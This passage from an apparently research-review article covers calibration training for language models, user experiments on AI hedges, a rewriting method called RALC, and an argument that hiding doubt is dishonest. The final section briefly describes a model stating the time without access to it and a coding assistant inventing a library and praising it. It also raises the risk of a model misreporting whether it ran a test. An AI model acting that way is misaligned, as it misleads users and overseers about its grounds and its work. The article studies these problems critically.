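| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
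| Standard RL | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| RLMF | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Standard RL clearly failed to generalise on Qwen3-8B. The model became much more faithful on PopQA and somewhat more faithful on SimpleQA, which also asks for obscure facts. But its score fell on six of the nine new tests, including from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval, a dataset for studying hallucinations. The same training improved Llama's score on all nine tests.

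RLMF removed the problem, and both models scored at least 0.81 on every test. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the added reward for accurate self-judgement. But that reward also weights faithfulness up to twice as heavily in the better answers, and this extra weight alone may explain some of the improvement. The result held when HaluEval, unanswerable questions or mathematical word problems replaced PopQA as the training data, with averages of 0.80 or 0.81 across the ten tests.

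Liu and colleagues also write that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), Eikema and colleagues' supervised method, mainly helps on questions like those in its training set. Their own scores do not plainly support this. FUT improved Llama's score by 0.09 on PopQA but by 0.15 on competition mathematics, and Qwen3's by 0.04 on PopQA but by 0.09 on MMLU. A more serious problem is that Qwen3's average accuracy fell from 55% to 38% after FUT, which is meant to leave a model's answers unchanged.

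Faithfulness may transfer to new subjects more easily than factual calibration. To be faithful, a model needs only to estimate whether it would give the same answer again, so it can score well in a new field even if it is consistently wrong there. The RLMF results therefore don't show that readers can rely on the model's confidence in an unfamiliar subject.

### The results by kind of change

The table puts the main results together. Arrows run from the model before the training in question to the model after it.

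| Kind of change | Study and model size | From training to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Mathematics to new problems from the same set | ECE 0.21 → 0.03, AUROC 0.64 → 0.81 |
| New dataset | Yang and colleagues (LoGU), 7B and 8B | Biographies and similar texts to ASQA | FA 71 → 84 and 78 → 87; UA 69 and 55 |
| New format | Yang and colleagues (UNCLE), 8B | Long answers to short | Unknown facts hedged: 2% → 71% |
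| New format | Yang and colleagues (UNCLE), 8B | Short answers to long | Unknown facts hedged: 1% → 13% |
| New subject | Lin and colleagues, 175B | Addition and subtraction to other arithmetic | Moderate calibration |
| New subject | Damani and colleagues, 7B | HotpotQA to six other tests | ECE 0.40 → 0.21, AUROC 0.54 → 0.68 |
| New subject | Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Mathematics to GPQA | ECE 0.42 → 0.09, AUROC unchanged at 0.58 |
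| New subject | Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Mathematics to GPQA | ECE 0.25 → 0.03, AUROC 0.63 → 0.73 |
| New subject | Wang and colleagues, 8B | Mathematics to 16 tests, eight in other fields | ECE lower in 61 of 80 comparisons |
| New subject and task | Liu and colleagues, RLMF, 8B (Qwen3) | PopQA to nine other tests | Faithfulness 0.54 → 0.83 |
| New subject and task | Liu and colleagues, standard RL, 8B (Qwen3) | PopQA to nine other tests | Faithfulness 0.54 → 0.48 |

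Apart from GPT-3, which Lin and colleagues tested only on arithmetic, the largest model in these studies has 30 billion parameters. The evidence is weakest for new kinds of task. Questions about hallucinations or with no answer differ from ordinary trivia, but a grader can still check the reply to each. Yang and colleagues' LoGU paper leaves summarisation, translation and grammar checking to future work. In a summary, the uncertainty may be about what a source means or which parts of it matter, and a grader has no answer key for either.

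### Self-knowledge or surface cues

When hedging carries over to new questions, the model may have learned to use a general signal of whether it knows something. Or it may have learned cues that correlate with errors, such as an obscure name, a long number or the style of a difficult exam. The difference matters because cues can stop predicting errors without warning. A model that doubts obscure names will hedge about the location of a little-known village even when it has learned it, and will confidently repeat a common myth about a famous person.

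Several results suggest that models rely on cues in the question. The overall level of confidence often fails to carry over to new questions even when the ranking of answers by confidence does, which would happen if the model had partly learned how hard its training questions were. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on data built from Mistral's errors, it lost only two or three points on most measures, which suggests that much of what LoGU teaches concerns facts that are hard for any model of that size. In CALIBER, the 7B model's confidence on new subjects rose by only 5 points on average after it gave a right answer and fell by less than 4 after a wrong one, so most of its stated confidence came from the question. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early estimate picks up cues about subject, format and difficulty, which may be why their method holds up on new subjects.

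Other results are hard to explain by cues in the question. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version that stated its confidence only before reasoning. With the 7B model, its AUROC was 0.68 on mathematics and 0.61 on TriviaQA. The methods that rated a finished answer scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on TriviaQA, so the answer must have provided useful information. FUT likewise led a model to express different degrees of doubt about different answers to the same question.

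Training on mathematics also improved the ranking of trivia answers by confidence. Mathematics problems can't teach a model which film directors are obscure, but the model may already have had that information. The 7B model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.763 before any calibration training and rose only to 0.809 afterwards. This fits the view that fine-tuning connects a model's stated confidence to information it already has. That information could include how familiar a name is, which is a surface cue but also a reasonable sign of whether the model has learned much about the person.

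A better test would compare two models on the same facts. If Llama can correctly give only the first of two films' running times and Mistral only the second, each should hedge on the running time it can't give, and the films' obscurity couldn't explain the difference. UNCLE already records which facts each model gets right, so researchers could run this test on the facts that only one of the two gets right.

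## What expressed uncertainty changes for users and for honesty

Developers who train a model to hedge assume that readers will check a claim marked "I'm not sure" and rely on one stated plainly. The experiments below test this assumption on people, but they use wording that the researchers wrote or selected themselves, rather than a model trained to hedge.

### Hedges that match the facts

Zhou and colleagues, who measured how rarely chat models hedged in 2023, also studied how people respond to hedges. They set up a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, in which an AI agent called Marvin offered help. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later, with little besides this wording to guide them.

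People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed confidence or was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. Omitting a hedge therefore had about the same effect as saying "I'm certain", which is why uncertainty suppression matters even in a model that never explicitly expresses confidence. When the opening mixed confidence with some doubt, some people relied on it and others did not.

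In the next experiments, people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so trusting all of them would also have scored zero. Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 new people for each version:

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions, misleading rounds | Good decisions, later rounds |
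|---|---|---|
| Confident when wrong five times early on | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful when right five times early on | 66% | 98% |

In a third version, the wording matched the facts throughout, and people made good decisions 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of Marvin's confident answers and almost none of the doubtful ones.

People recovered fully from Marvin's misplaced doubt but not from its misplaced confidence, even though its wording was accurate in all the later rounds of both versions. Those who had seen confident errors also began to trust hedged answers, which were all wrong. They relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% for people who had not seen such errors. This suggests that suppressing uncertainty does more lasting harm than unneeded hedging. The groups were small, though, and everyone was from the United States and answered one kind of question.

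### Hedges placed at random

Marvin's hedges were nearly always right, which no trained model can match. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead tested hedges that had no connection with accuracy. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

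One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, Kim and colleagues added a hedge to the start of a randomly chosen half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Measure | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
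| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both agreement and accuracy, and neither effect was statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

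Surprisingly, random hedges helped. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, a difference that was not significant. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general instead of more careful about particular answers. General caution helps when half of an AI's answers are wrong. If 95% were right, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers, so this experiment is poor evidence that badly placed hedges are harmless.

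The hedges did change how people used individual answers. People in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, but they still agreed with 73% of the hedged answers. People with no AI got the most questions right and spent less time on each question than the group that saw unhedged answers. Because the system was so unreliable, hedging mainly undid some of the harm of consulting it.

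### Wrong advice and people's own "I don't know"

AI advice also affects whether people admit that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, almost always got wrong. Following good advice is sensible, so only bad advice can show whether people rely on it too much.

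In one experiment with 310 people, those without access to the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions. Those who could consult it declined only 3%. Declining meant leaving the answer blank, typing nonsense or writing something like "I don't know", while a tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. The other experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
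|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| On request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with money at stake and reminders | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake and reminders | 39% | 7% |

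People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These stakes led them to ask for advice less often and to answer more accurately when the AI was available, but did little to get them to say "I don't know" again. Across the conditions without money, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some must have given up answers they could have got right. People's average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

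These figures concern people's own admissions of ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary whether the AI hedged, so their results don't show whether a hedge would have helped. Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason to expect it would, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that many people would follow the advice anyway. Repeating the experiment with hedges on half of the advice would show whether they help. The researchers would probably have to code the replies by hand again, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both unreliable at recognising when a person had declined to answer.

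People are also bad at detecting wrong advice on their own. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 participants followed an AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Users could therefore benefit a lot if the model indicated which answers to doubt.

Newer models still make errors without hedging. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right, but all three wrongly answered a question about what a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The correct answer was a Toyota Aygo. One answer was a scooter, another was a Toyota Auris, and the third was that she doesn't drive a car of her own. None of them included a phrase like "I'm not sure". This is only one example, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more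 confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same pattern of fewer hallucinations and equally confident wording.

### One hedge, many readings

Even a reader who notices a hedge may misjudge how much doubt it expresses. People disagree so widely about words like "possible" that a model which always used them in their average sense would still mislead many readers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat this disagreement as part of what a hedge conveys. They represent each hedged statement by a Beta distribution, a curve showing which probabilities readers are likely to take from it. The curve has two parameters, α and β:

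average perceived probability = α ÷ (α + β)

agreement among readers = α + β

Suppose two phrases both convey a 60% chance on average. For the first, α = 12 and β = 8, and readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so they mostly agree. For the second, α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, and the standard deviation is 28 points, so one reader may think the claim almost certain while another thinks it unlikely.

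Their method, RALC, rewrites a finished answer and needs no fine-tuning of the model that wrote it:

1. Estimate a confidence distribution for the answer, from its wording, its token probabilities or agreement among samples.
2. Correct the average with a formula fitted to graded answers.
3. Search a list of hedges for the five whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges.

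Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on answers from five open models to questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading test SQuAD 2.0. It worked best when it used agreement among 20 samples. On new questions from the dataset used to fit the correction, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. On questions from a different dataset, it fell by 30% to 62%. Without the list of hedges, the rewriting model's wording followed the intended confidence much less closely.

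However, the "readers" in these tests were three small language models, each rating every statement three times. The researchers checked them against human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, but nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions with the rewritten answers. Agreement among samples also doesn't measure agreement among readers. If 14 of 20 samples agree, RALC sets α to 14 and β to 6, and the two always add up to 20, however ambiguous the eventual wording.

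The paper also introduces a score called Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much readers would have to revise their view on learning the truth. (Despite its name, it compares wording with the truth, so it does not measure faithful calibration.) After a right claim α rises by 1, after a wrong one β does, and the score is

(α + β) × divergence of the new distribution from the old one

Lower scores are better. For the two phrases that both convey 60%, the formula gives:

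| Phrase | Claim is right | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readers agree (α = 12, β = 8) | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Readers disagree (α = 1.2, β = 0.8) | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Yeh and colleagues reasonably designed the score to penalize an error more when readers agree on the wrong impression. But the ambiguous phrase scores better here even when the claim is right. RALC does not train on this score, and a developer who did would risk pushing a model towards words that readers interpret differently.

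### Hedging as part of honesty

Whether or not hedges improve people's decisions, a model that hides its doubt may be failing to be honest. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A plain assertion presents a claim as one that the speaker has good grounds for.
2. A model often has an internal signal that a claim is doubtful, such as disagreement among its own samples.
3. If it states such a claim plainly, it gives readers a false impression of how good its grounds are.
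4. Honesty requires a speaker not to give false impressions of this kind.
5. So honesty requires a model to hedge the claims that it internally doubts.

DeVilling defends the first premise with the work of J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied what speakers do by speaking. Anyone who asserts "The meeting is at 3 PM" claims to be in a position to know, and a model that asserts it without access to the calendar makes that claim with no basis. The Marvin experiments support the premise for AI systems, since people relied on plain statements about as much as on confident ones.

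The second premise is true of only some errors. If a model gives the same false date every time, its answers don't disagree, so by this argument it may state the date plainly without being dishonest. The argument therefore supports faithful calibration, but the case for factual calibration has to rest on readers' needs rather than honesty.

A common objection to the second premise is that a language model has no beliefs, and so no doubt to conceal. DeVilling agrees that models lack beliefs and intentions, but argues that their output can still function as a claim to knowledge because readers treat it as one. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty misleads the driver in the same way. This reply supports the third premise but weakens the conclusion, because nobody would call the gauge dishonest. DeVilling takes a similar view, comparing the model's output to "bullshit" in the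 philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for its truth. If so, the duty to avoid false impressions falls on the developer, who chose the training and can change it.

Hedging can also be a way to avoid blame. A model that adds "I may be wrong" to everything is never caught in a confident error, and its developer can point to the warning when a user comes to harm. But when every claim is hedged, readers can't tell which ones to check. The argument supports expressing doubt only where the model has it. Good measures also penalise needless hedges, which worsen a model's faithfulness score and Brier score just as missing ones do. The objection's point about responsibility is harder to answer by measurement. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment still went along with most of the hedged medical answers, so a developer can't assume that a warning has shifted the risk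 to the user.

Users may prefer decisive answers. Annotators chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones, and first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI search engine, which one participant found too non-committal to trust. Yet people who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges. Someone comparing two answers can see which is more decisive but often can't see which is wrong, so the preference is weak evidence of what they would choose if they knew. It is still a reason to avoid frequent hedging. Unneeded hedges lose users' goodwill and take up their time. People who saw impersonal hedges spent 2.2 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.8 on the others.

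How much uncertainty a model should express also depends on what it is used for. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model used for entertainment could state claims plainly at lower confidence than one used for critical work. DeVilling instead proposes fixed levels, under which a model would state claims plainly above 90% confidence, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and express doubt prominently below 60%. This scheme has no rule for confidence between 80% and 90%, and a model following it would hedge film quiz answers as heavily as medical advice at the same confidence.

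A developer who accepts the argument could test a model against it by reporting how often the model hedges its right claims and how often it hedges its wrong ones. Published figures don't include these rates. The developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined gave no calibration scores, and OpenAI's published refusal rates don't show how a model words the answers it does give.

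### Doubt about facts and candour about other matters

When a model is trained to hedge, its hedges are only as informative as the labels or rewards used to train it. The base models that Chen and colleagues studied copied the hedging conventions of their training texts, and a fine-tuned model can likewise learn a pattern in its labels that has little to do with how likely its answers are to be correct. Methods that rewrite the answer afterwards have the same problem, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RALC, can do no better than the confidence signal it receives.

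The labels also cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly facts and problems with an answer key. DeVilling describes a commercial model that in October 2024 gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user asked if it was sure, it admitted that it had no access to the current time. In another case, a coding assistant wrote a program for a library that doesn't exist and praised the library's speed. A model that learns to express uncertainty about who directed a film may still fail to disclose which tools it lacks, or to report truthfully whether it ran a test or why it recommended one product over another.

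Such failures could do more harm when a model hedges well on facts. The people who played 50 rounds with an accurate Marvin learned to trust almost everything it stated with confidence. A user who has learned the same habit from a model's factual answers may also trust its confident statements about its own work, where nobody has trained or tested its hedges.
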